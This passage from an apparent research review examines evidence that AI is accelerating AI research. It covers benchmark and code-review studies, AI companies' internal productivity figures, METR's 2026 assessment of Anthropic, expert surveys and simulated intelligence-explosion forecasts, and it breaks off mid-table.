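These scores are from early 2026, and later systems have done better. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) describes several of these systems, which improved results by organising the agent's work, for example by recording which data helped. The paper's own project produces practice tasks for training models to do post-training. *TrainExplorer* (2026) uses the same 28 combinations of model and benchmark to compare newer agents, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

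In April 2026 Anthropic tested AI systems as researchers on weak-to-strong supervision, the problem of training a capable model when only a weaker one is available to label the examples. The problem stands in for that of people supervising future AI systems that surpass them. The usual score is the share of lost performance that a method recovers. For example, if the weak model gets 60% of answers right and the strong model gets 90% after training on correct labels, a method that brings the strong model to 75% using the weak model's labels has recovered half the gap. Chan and colleagues report that the AI systems, working autonomously, produced better solutions than human experts did. The problem suits automation unusually well because a computer can score every attempt.

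The AI Scientist, a system developed by the Japanese company Sakana AI and academic partners, generates research ideas, runs experiments and writes up the results as papers. The team described it in *Nature* in March 2026. They had submitted three of its papers to a workshop at a leading machine learning conference, and one scored well enough in peer review to be accepted. However, people chose which papers to submit, and workshops accept a much larger share of papers than the main conferences do. The experiment therefore shows that AI can produce a modest publishable paper from start to finish, but not that it can do so reliably or that the findings would speed up anyone's research.

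Judgement has proved harder to automate than execution. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) describes two tests from the November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers judged none of them useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Chan and colleagues report that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days.

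But they also cite work in which AI was more accurate than experts at predicting which research ideas would succeed. Choosing between ideas already proposed may be easier to learn, because past experiments show which ones worked. Nobody has comparable answers for what makes a new evaluation worth running.

### Passing tests and producing usable work

Automatic marking makes large tests practical, but it misses much of what people want from the work. In another study, METR (2026) measured this gap using SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source software projects. An AI system passes if its code satisfies the project's automatic tests. METR asked four maintainers of three of these projects to review 296 AI-written solutions as if they were deciding whether to add them to the software. The reviewers didn't know whether a person or an AI had written the code.

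The maintainers also reviewed 47 human solutions that the projects had already accepted, and approved only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's approval rate by 68%, so a model with 34% approval would get an adjusted score of 50%. Even after this correction, maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI solutions that passed the tests. The adjusted approval rate averaged 24 percentage points below the test score.

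Many of the rejected solutions worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke another part of the software or did not really fix the problem. Approval also seemed to be rising about 10 points a year more slowly than test scores, but this difference shrank and lost statistical significance when METR looked only at models that were the best available when released.

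The models had one attempt, whereas human developers normally get comments and try again. METR thinks better instructions could remove many of the faults. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, so the figure of one half may well be too high for current systems. But Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

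Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the gap is far wider for research at AI companies. He puts the horizons extrapolated from benchmarks at 33 times those OpenAI reports for its internal tasks. The ratio is shaky because he compares OpenAI's data with an extrapolation rather than METR's own measurements, but the code review study found a gap in the same direction.

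### From test results to the feedback loop

A developer trial measures labour uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up people's work, but even a perfect trial would measure it only for programming. Suppose programming takes half of a researcher's time and AI cuts that half by 20%. The whole job takes 10% less time, which is like having 11% more researchers. In the growth equation, this speeds up progress by about 4% if λ is 0.4 and about 16% if λ is 1.4. Most of the uncertainty in this example comes from λ, which no developer trial can measure.

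The strength of the feedback also depends on how fast uplift rises from one generation of AI to the next. METR's two trials give only a very imprecise estimate of this. Average task time with AI went from 1.19 times the time without it in the first trial to 0.82 times for returning developers in the second, which would mean that the benefit of AI grew by 45% (1.19/0.82) within about a year. But combining the ends of the two intervals gives anything from a 6% fall to more than a doubling, even before allowing for the tasks that developers held back.

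Running PostTrainBench on each new generation of agents would give a cleaner trend, because the chip, the time limit and the raw models stay the same. It would show how much AI improves at one kind of research as its general ability rises, one of the steps in Cunningham and colleagues' loop. It would not show whether methods found on small models work on the largest ones. It also can't measure how quickly ideas get harder to find, because every agent starts from the same raw models, with all the easy improvements still available. A company improving its best model has already made those improvements.

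## Observed acceleration inside AI companies

Figures from inside AI companies reflect how hard it is to improve their best models, which small tests cannot show. But the companies decide what to measure and how much to publish.

### The companies' own figures

In June 2026 Anthropic reported that its typical engineer was adding eight times as much finished code per day to the company's shared software as in 2024. Tom's Hardware reported at the time that Claude wrote more than 80% of this code.

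Both figures have since risen. Anthropic's October filing to go public puts Claude's share of the company's code at over 90% in September, and the code contributed per engineer in the third quarter at more than 45 times the 2024 level, according to *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (Infobae, 2026). In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised this work, and the estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, so Claude was partly rating its own contribution.

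The amount of code written is a poor measure of research. Anthropic called the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality. AI may also write longer code, engineers may ask for programs that nobody would have bothered to write by hand, and programming is only part of their work. If the two figures count the same thing, code per engineer rose more than fivefold between the second and third quarters, and it is hard to believe that productivity rose as much in three months.

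Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving a personal view that some colleagues dispute, argues that the eightfold figure still implies that coding agents alone have more than doubled researchers' output, provided that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. In a simplified model, research output is the square root of code multiplied by all other work. With other work unchanged, eight times the code gives √8, or about 2.8, times the output. If half of the new code is padding, useful code increases only fourfold and output doubles.

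Anthropic's tests of particular skills are easier to interpret. Tom's Hardware reports that Claude succeeded on 76% of the company's hardest and least clearly specified coding tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. In another test, each new model tries to make a piece of training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview, then unreleased, made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. But a company gains much less if its real training code is already efficient.

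On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had met its goal of building an automated "research intern". It defined this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

OpenAI's researchers were also writing code faster and running more experiments. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* that the company's agents did three days of work for every day its human researchers worked. Researchers spent around $600 a day on AI tokens, and some spent more than $7,000, according to ITPro's *OpenAI says some researchers are blowing through $7,000 in AI tokens*.

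Three extra days of work would make research four times as fast only if the agents' work were as valuable as the researchers' and nothing else slowed the research. OpenAI expected overall progress to lag behind these measures because people still set priorities and judge which results to pursue. In its November follow-up, OpenAI added its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which measures how capable the models are rather than how busy the researchers are.

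Staff estimates have their own problems. In April 2026, Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold productivity gain from AI. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, thought so large a gain very unlikely. Its *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that, taken literally, the figure means Anthropic would be equally well off if its technical staff lost all AI assistance but could do four hours of work in every hour, including meetings and thinking. METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its sample size, coarse questions and framing, and concluded that the results provided little evidence about risk.

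### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

An outside assessment can check the companies' figures against internal data. METR examined Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, using the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, and published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November.

They interviewed about 15 employees and studied benchmark scores, training compute, staffing, AI usage and staff surveys. They also saw scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future one. But Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that they did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

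METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict reviewed the member's work. METR also acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. However, the result does not look like wishful thinking. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) reports that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration.

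The main measure is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how fast Anthropic's scores rose before and after October 2025.

| Analysis | Recent pace relative to the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5–2.8) |
| Range across other analysis choices | 1.1–2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

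The overall judgement uses March 2024 to October 2025 as its baseline and covers only well-specified tasks, which a computer or a language model can grade. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a LessWrong thread that replots METR's graph, puts the newer trend at about 29 points a year. An estimate of a 1.9-fold acceleration therefore implies an earlier pace of about 15 points a year.

METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent improvement. Alternatively, other developers may tune their models more heavily to benchmarks, in which case 1.9 could be the better guide to Anthropic's progress. The choice of figure matters because at 1.4 times the old pace, a year brings less than five extra months of progress.

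METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%. If the pace has doubled, progress without AI would then be about 1.2 times as fast as before. METR thinks other factors probably contributed to the initial acceleration in late 2025.

AI could not yet make major contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, though Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life". METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

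Outsiders can examine the benchmark trend but must largely trust METR on what caused it. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety before METR had reached a conclusion.

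### Other explanations for the faster pace

Before METR's assessment, Todd offered several sceptical explanations for Mythos Preview's unusually good result in the spring. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* suggested that the result might be a fluke, that Anthropic might just have caught up after lagging behind, or that the company might have used an unusually large amount of training compute. Mythos cost about five times as much to use, which suggested that the model was about five times the size. One such increase brings future abilities forward, but a company cannot keep repeating it at that rate.

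METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. The unreleased models also make a fluke less likely. Mowshowitz points out that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos followed by progress at the old pace, but that this explanation fails once the unreleased models are included. Adding them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

A jump could still explain part of the increase. When dprkay fitted a jump at Mythos, a later pace about 1.6 times the earlier one matched the data quite well. With so few models, small changes in where a trend starts have a large effect on the result.

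Benchmark tuning is harder to rule out. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggested that Anthropic might optimise its models more heavily for its internal benchmarks, which would inflate its scores relative to those from Epoch AI's independent tests. But a constant amount of tuning would raise every score without changing the trend. Tuning would create a false acceleration only if it had increased after October 2025, and the published evidence cannot rule that out.

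The same distinction applies to Naam's argument from September, two months before METR's findings, that benchmarks greatly overstate what AI can do in research at AI companies. METR's assessment does not refute him, because its index consists of benchmarks and METR is unsure how far they reflect messier work. But a large gap between benchmarks and real work is compatible with rapid progress. If the real tasks AI could handle were always one-thirtieth as long as benchmarks suggested, their length would still grow at the same rate. Naam's objection counts against the acceleration only if the gap is widening.

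Records of actual discoveries could provide a check that does not depend on benchmarks. In August, Cunningham and Rush published *Have We Seen an Acceleration in Discoveries?* in METR's *Notes*, using public data on cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms to investigate whether language models had increased the rate of discovery. Such data can miss improvements that a company keeps secret, and they also reflect how many people are looking and how quickly they publish. The study cannot cover discoveries made in the autumn, a gap that METR's access to unpublished models at Anthropic does not fill.

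The most serious rival explanation appeared after METR's assessment. In a comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous LessWrong writer nostalgebraist notes that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, which are trained by reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. AI agents were then too weak to have caused the change. Anthropic's progress roughly doubled in speed about a year later, so it may have received the same boost late. Each company has had only one such speedup.

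METR's published evidence does not settle this. METR partly agrees with nostalgebraist, since it thinks other factors helped in late 2025, and its reasons for crediting AI with most of the current acceleration are redacted. Anthropic's researchers also gave differing explanations. According to dprkay, two of the 11 quoted by METR named hiring as the largest factor or one of the two largest, and another favoured a redacted cause unrelated to AI. The fact that the faster pace has lasted a year does not clearly favour continuing help from AI, because OpenAI's progress also stayed on a roughly straight line after its 2024 acceleration.

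### Anthropic's threshold for dramatic acceleration

The size and cause of the speed-up also matter for Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules for managing dangerous capabilities. The policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarises its two conditions:

- Anthropic observes or expects overall capabilities to improve twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research.
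- Automation of AI research is a plausible cause, as opposed to faster growth in compute or other inputs.

In the public version of its risk report, Anthropic's position in August was that it had not reached a doubling. Benzinga (2026) reports that the company had become less confident of this because its most concrete tests no longer captured further improvement. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below a factor of two, and that the company thought this was more likely too high than too low but still considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated that one of the leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

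*Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR concluded the public version understated the acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

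By the time of its stock market filing, Anthropic had acknowledged that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra, who took no part in METR's assessment, thinks the company has already met it. That is a reasonable reading of METR's overall judgement, and an AI share of 80% would probably satisfy the second condition. But the index covers well-specified tasks rather than the overall capabilities that the threshold concerns, and a speed-up of 1.4 would fall well short of the threshold.

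### From a doubled pace to a tenfold uplift

Cotra argues that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have made researchers much more than twice as fast.

Cotra treats a model's capability as the product of training compute and software efficiency, so the growth rates of the two add. Suppose each normally contributes one unit of growth a year, for a total of two. To double the total to four while compute still contributes one, software must contribute three, which means improving three times as fast as usual. If software normally contributes twice as much as compute, the required factor is 2.5. She uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for doubts about the size of the acceleration and how much of it AI caused.

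The second step estimates how much labour the software progress requires. Cotra assumes that labour (L) and experiment compute (K) matter equally, so research effort is √(KL). If compute grows no faster than before, a 2- to 3-fold increase in effort requires 4 to 9 times the labour.

The last step accounts for ideas getting harder to find. Faster progress uses up the easy improvements sooner, so the labour that first doubled the pace is no longer enough to maintain it. For example, if each doubling of software efficiency raised the labour needed for the next by 30%, two extra doublings would turn a sixfold requirement into a tenfold one (6 × 1.3² ≈ 10). Cotra estimates that the requirement is about tenfold, though she thinks substantially more or less is plausible.

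Cotra uses "tenfold uplift" to mean that researchers work as if they had ten days for every calendar day. This is more useful than having ten times as many researchers, who would duplicate one another's work. Anthropic's staff informally report an uplift of about 12, which fits Cotra's estimate. Their reports are weak support for it, because developers in METR's first trial badly misjudged how AI affected their own speed.

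The second step is particularly sensitive to how easily labour can replace experiment compute. The earlier formula for the elasticity of substitution, σ, gives the following labour requirements, before any allowance for harder ideas:

| σ | Software progress 2 times as fast | 2.5 times | 3 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.3 times the labour | 4.7 | 6.1 |
| 1 (Cotra's assumption) | 4 | 6.3 | 9 |
| 0.83 | 4.5 | 7.7 | 12 |
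| 0.5 | Unlimited labour | Impossible | Impossible |

The estimated uplift depends even more on the assumed acceleration. If Anthropic's overall pace has risen only 1.4-fold, and software and compute normally contribute equally, software would have to improve 1.8 times as fast. Squaring this gives an uplift of just over three. A large contribution from hiring or a new training method would lower the figure further. Cotra's argument therefore explains well what a doubling caused by AI would require, but it is not evidence that AI caused one.

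### Why a doubled pace may not keep doubling

A company that stays at twice its old pace makes two years' worth of progress every year. Compounding acceleration means that the additional progress raises the pace again. Suppose each two years' worth of progress, measured at the old pace, doubles the speed. Starting from a doubled pace, the first two years' worth takes twelve months, the next takes six, and the next takes three:

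| Time from now | Progress at a constant doubled pace | Progress if the pace keeps doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 2 years | 2 years |
| 18 months | 3 years | 4 years |
| 21 months | 3.5 years | 6 years |

The two cases are identical for the first twelve months, about as long as the period METR measured, so METR's estimate of the recent pace cannot establish that the acceleration will compound. Cotra writes that if it does, simple extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year.

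Whether the acceleration sustains itself depends on how much each gain in capability increases research effort. Cunningham and colleagues' calibration suggests that each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index would need to add at least 11% to research effort. If a point on Anthropic's index is worth the same, a rise of 29 points would have to multiply effort at least 20-fold. Cotra's tenfold uplift falls short, even if labour is the only input to research, and it includes any benefit from AI before October 2025. The comparison is rough, and the latest gains may have raised productivity more than the average gain did, but a doubled pace and a tenfold uplift are both compatible with feedback that is still too weak to sustain acceleration.

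Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, reaches a similarly cautious conclusion by considering the steps of the loop separately. Recent models seem to have increased research labour far more than he expected, which makes full automation likely to arrive sooner. If AI labour caused the doubling, it also counts against the strictest theories of compute bottlenecks, which predict that extra labour achieves little unless compute growth accelerates too, as the row for a σ of 0.5 shows.

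Davidson thinks that compute could still become a bottleneck later and that progress may depend on ever larger training runs, though METR's failure to find a bottleneck is some evidence against this. He considers the assessment moderate evidence for an intelligence explosion and thinks it "still could go either way". He expects full automation to make progress two to three times as fast, even if progress does not keep accelerating afterwards.

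## Surveys, forecasting panels and simulated timelines

METR assessed Anthropic while people still directed the research. How fast AI would improve once they stopped is a matter of prediction. Most published forecasts estimate when a given level of AI will arrive, but some surveys include direct questions about speed, and a few simulations calculate it from stated assumptions.

### What AI researchers expect

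AI Impacts surveyed machine-learning researchers in 2016, 2022 and 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 results. For that survey, AI Impacts wrote to people who had published at one of six leading venues in 2022, offered them $50 each, and got 2,778 responses from 18,459 working addresses, a rate of 15%. Each question went to a random subset, so only about 300 people answered the questions on an intelligence explosion.

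These questions start from "high-level machine intelligence", the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. For one of them, respondents read an argument that if AI does nearly all research and development, improvements in AI will accelerate technological progress, including progress in AI, and that this feedback could make technological progress more than ten times as fast in less than five years. They then answer the question, "How likely do you find this argument to be broadly correct?"

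The median answer was 41–60% in all three surveys, but individual answers varied widely. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that 29% of respondents in 2016 put the chance that the argument was right above 60%, and 50% put it at 40% or less.

The other two questions ask for probabilities at fixed times after high-level machine intelligence arrives:

| Median probability | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
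|---|---|---|---|
| Technological progress dramatically faster within 2 years | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| The same within 30 years | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| AI vastly better than humans within 2 years | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| The same within 30 years | 50% | 60% | 60% |

Between 2022 and 2023, ChatGPT was released and researchers moved their expected date for high-level machine intelligence from 2060 to 2047, but their answers about the speed of take-off did not change. They may see speed as a separate question from when the technology arrives. They may also have answered with round numbers because they had hardly considered the question.

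Another survey answer fits poorly with a software-driven explosion. Grace and colleagues asked how much slower AI progress would have been over the past decade if various inputs had been halved. Respondents thought that halving the fall in computing costs would have slowed progress most, and that halving researcher effort or progress in algorithms would have slowed it least. If they are right, large numbers of artificial researchers would achieve less than many models imply. But suspiciously many respondents answered 0% or 100%, which suggests that some misunderstood the question.

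As of January 2026, AI Impacts listed no results from a later survey wave on its blog. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a newer survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development, though this is a policy view rather than a forecast of take-off speed.

### How the wording changes the answer

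Grace and colleagues asked about machines doing every *task* and about machines doing every *occupation*, which are nearly the same event. The combined forecast gave an even chance of the first by 2047, but of the second only by 2116.

The form of the question also affects the answers. Some respondents named the year by which high-level machine intelligence would have a 50% chance of existing, and others gave the probability that it would exist after 10, 20 and 40 years. The 50% date was 17 years away for the first group and 34 for the second. All the numerical questions about speed used the second form, with fixed periods of 2 and 30 years. If the form has the same effect on those questions, the answers suggest a slower take-off than the first form would have. AI Impacts does not know which form is more accurate.

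The Forecasting Research Institute had a different problem with its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a monthly survey of computer scientists, economists, technologists and the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes it as a way to track what these groups believe about AI and why. The institute first reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" progress by 2030. But *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"* (2025) points out that the panel had instead estimated what percentage of panellists would choose "rapid" as the best description of progress at the end of 2030.

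A panelist who is sure that progress will be moderate, but expects 23% of colleagues to call it rapid, gives the same answer as one who sees a 23% chance that everybody will call it rapid. The answers therefore do not measure how likely the panel thinks rapid progress is. The institute later corrected its wording, according to a comment on *Introducing LEAP* (2025).

### A pilot study on acceleration

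METR (2025) and the same institute asked participants a much more precise question, which was how likely effective compute (computing power multiplied by software efficiency) was to grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. If effective compute had grown tenfold a year over those six years, matching that growth would require a millionfold increase in two years.

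Eight specialists in AI forecasting gave this threefold acceleration a median chance of 20%. Ten superforecasters, people with outstanding records on general questions, gave it 8%. The two groups almost agreed, at 20.5% and 18%, when they assumed that AI would beat human researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month. Much of their disagreement about speed therefore came from different expectations of how good AI would become at research.

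The specialists and the superforecasters disagreed about the consequences. The specialists gave a median chance above 18% to each of four extreme events, such as world energy use doubling or halving within a year. The superforecasters gave each event less than 0.5%. A large gap remained even when both groups assumed that progress had become ten times as fast.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses this pilot to illustrate expert disagreement, although 18 people is a small sample for that purpose. METR warns that the specialists do not represent AI experts in general and that some participants' estimates differ by several orders of magnitude.

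### Interviews inside and outside the companies

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Only two clearly rejected the idea that AI could recursively improve itself, though 16 raised technical doubts about explosive growth. Fifteen distinguished between generating research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected generating ideas to be harder to automate.

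Researchers at leading AI companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. Company staff pointed to their first-hand experience of fast progress. But neither group is a neutral sample. People who believe AI research can be automated are more likely to join these companies, which also need to impress investors. Academics described a culture that rewards criticism, in which talk of an intelligence explosion can make someone look like a crackpot.

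How Field and colleagues recruited participants adds to the problem. They invited 182 people, and 25 agreed. They had found seven of the 25 by searching for papers on subjects such as "intelligence explosion" and reached ten through contacts. People who accept such an invitation probably take the subject more seriously than those who ignore it. Participants also heard a definition that required only exponential growth, so they could agree that an explosion was possible while picturing very different speeds.

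### Simulating an explosion after full automation

In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) combine separate judgements into a probability. Their simulation starts when an AI company can replace each researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast, and it holds the company's stock of chips constant from then on. They assume that half of recent progress came from better software. With chips constant, software must therefore improve six times as fast as before to produce three years of overall progress in one year.

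Three inputs do most of the work:

| Input | Range | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate speed-up of software progress | 2–32 times | 8 times |
| Returns to research effort, r | 0.4–3.6 | 1.2 |
| Possible further gain in software efficiency | 10⁶–10¹⁶ | About 10¹⁰ |

For each run, the computer draws a value for every input from a log-uniform distribution, which makes equal ratios equally likely. An initial speed-up between 2 and 4 times is as likely as one between 16 and 32. The simulation then calculates how long each doubling of software takes:

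next doubling time = current doubling time × 2^(p(1/r − 1))

Here p measures how much extra researchers help when they work in parallel. Each doubling takes less time than the last while r is above 1. After each doubling, the simulation subtracts a constant from r, chosen so that r reaches zero at the limit of possible improvement.

Repeating this many times gives the following probabilities:

| Overall progress | Within one year | Within four months |
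|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years' worth | About 60% | About 40% |
| At least 10 years' worth | About 20% | About 10% |

To see how much depends on a single input, suppose p is 0.3, overall progress has meant a tenfold gain in effective compute each year, and the other inputs have their median values. Three years' worth of progress then takes about eight months. Moving one input at a time to either end of its range gives:

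| Input changed | Lowest value | Highest value |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate speed-up | 33 months | 2 months |
| Returns to research effort | 82 months | 5 months |
| Distance to the limit | 9 months | 8 months |

The limit hardly affects the first three years' worth of progress, but it matters a great deal for ten years' worth, which requires a gain of 10¹⁰. Roughly half the runs reach their limit before achieving that gain.

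The simulation cannot be more reliable than these ranges. It gives about a 60% chance that progress will accelerate after the initial jump because about 60% of a log-uniform distribution from 0.4 to 3.6 lies above 1. Davidson and Houlden also based their estimate of the initial speed-up partly on surveys of AI researchers, so their result is not independent of expert opinion. They call the model a "back-of-the-envelope calculation" and do not place much confidence in its exact numbers.

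### The AI 2027 take-off forecast

*AI 2027* is a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, set out the reasoning behind its speed. They assume that a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027 and estimate how long three further steps would take:

- A **superhuman coder** matches the best human programmers in AI research, but works much faster and in many copies.
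- A **superhuman AI researcher** does the same for the whole of AI research.
- A **superintelligent AI researcher** is vastly better at AI research than the best human.
- **Artificial superintelligence** is vastly better than the best human at every cognitive task.

For each step, they guess how many years people would need without AI help or additional training compute. They then estimate how much AI would multiply the speed of software progress at each milestone, and assume this speed-up rises gradually between milestones.

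| Milestone | Median date | 80% interval | Human-only years to the next milestone | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | March 2027 | Assumed | 4 (15% chance of 0) | 5 times |
| Superhuman AI researcher | July 2027 | March 2027–March 2028 | 19 | 25 times |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | November 2027 | May 2027–2034 | 95 | 250 times |
| Artificial superintelligence | April 2028 | June 2027–after 2100 | – | 2,000 times |

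The superhuman coder makes coding perhaps 100 times as fast but research only five times as fast, because people still choose the experiments and wait for the results.

The step from a superhuman to a superintelligent AI researcher shows how 19 years of work can fit into a few months. If the speed-up rises from 25 to 250 by a constant percentage for each year's worth of work, the step takes

19 × (1/25 − 1/250)/ln 10 ≈ 0.3 years

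or about three and a half months. If AI speeds up research only a fifth as much throughout, it takes about 18 months. The 80% interval for the human-only time runs from 2.3 to 380 years. With the original speed-ups, those two values make the step last two weeks or six years.

Given such wide ranges, the monthly dates look more precise than they are. The forecasters later added a disclaimer that they relied heavily on intuitive judgement because there was too little evidence to extrapolate from. They also expected slower progress than the scenario describes. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* reports that Kokotajlo's median date for the intelligence explosion had already moved to 2028 and that others on the team expected it later. It suggests that readers might treat the scenario as an "80th percentile fast" one.

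Davidson and Houlden roughly estimate a 20% chance that progress would be faster than in the scenario. They also cite Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, who doubt that a software-driven explosion would last beyond a tenfold gain in algorithms. If Erdil and Barnett are right, the explosion would end before producing even three years of progress, which requires a thousandfold gain in Davidson and Houlden's model.

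### The revised AI Futures model

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) replaced separate forecasts of arrival and take-off with a single simulation. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) divides the simulation into three stages. AI first automates coding. It then acquires "research taste", the judgement needed to choose good experiments, and finally drives an intelligence explosion.

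The first stage ends with an "automated coder", an AI so useful that the leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains that the original version used METR's time horizons to set how much effective compute an automated coder would require. This is a weakness, because such tests miss much of a programmer's job.

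The new model predicted full automation of coding three to five years later than the old one, largely because it included less help from AI while coding was only partly automated.

By August 2026, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the team, gave a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. In his version of the model, the chance that AI would be making progress at least 1.7 times as fast in November was less than 4%.

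METR's assessment of Anthropic then implied a factor of about 1.7 (2^0.8, for an 80% share of a doubling). In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) put this five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. All of them now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down, and they give a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

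The updated model kept only the simulated histories that matched METR's finding, which moved the median date for a superhuman AI researcher to February 2027. Also requiring AI to have sped up progress by a factor of 1.2 in May 2026 made the date later, because the selected histories were accelerating less sharply. Simpler methods gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

Filtering works well if reality followed one of the model's unlikely paths, but badly if the model left out something important, since the surviving histories share the same fault. Lifland and colleagues looked for reasons their model had been wrong but reached no firm conclusion. The result also depends on METR's least certain figures. If Anthropic's pace rose only 1.4-fold, attributing 80% of the rise to AI implies a factor of 1.3, and the case for such a large revision mostly disappears.

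In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with the direction of the change but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He worries that people are treating superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome instead of a realistic possibility.

### How the forecasts compare with events

Several forecasts had proved too slow by late 2026. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, researchers gave AI an even chance of proving theorems publishable in leading mathematics journals within 22 years, but AI was doing original mathematical research within three. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, the median LEAP expert expected AI to score 33% on a hard programming benchmark by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one set of the benchmark's questions soon after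 the survey closed, though later sets may be harder.

The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that the combined forecast in a survey about 2025 was about right on benchmarks, but underestimated AI companies' revenue growth and overestimated public attention to AI. The forecasters' median date for AI better than humans at every cognitive task was 2030, much earlier than the researchers' median in the AI Impacts survey.

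METR's pilot question remains open. Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed, not tripled, and METR measured it on a different scale. The two-year period must end before 2029, so it has to start by about the beginning of 2027. Progress would have to average three times the old pace almost from now on.

None of these results tests how fast AI would improve after full automation.

### Recent public positions

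Cunningham and colleagues report a forecast by Jack Clark. Paul Christiano gave his forecast in the interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026). *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) reports forecasts by Kokotajlo and Erdil.

| Forecaster | Date | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Clark | May 2026 | 60% chance by the end of 2028 of AI that could build its own successor |
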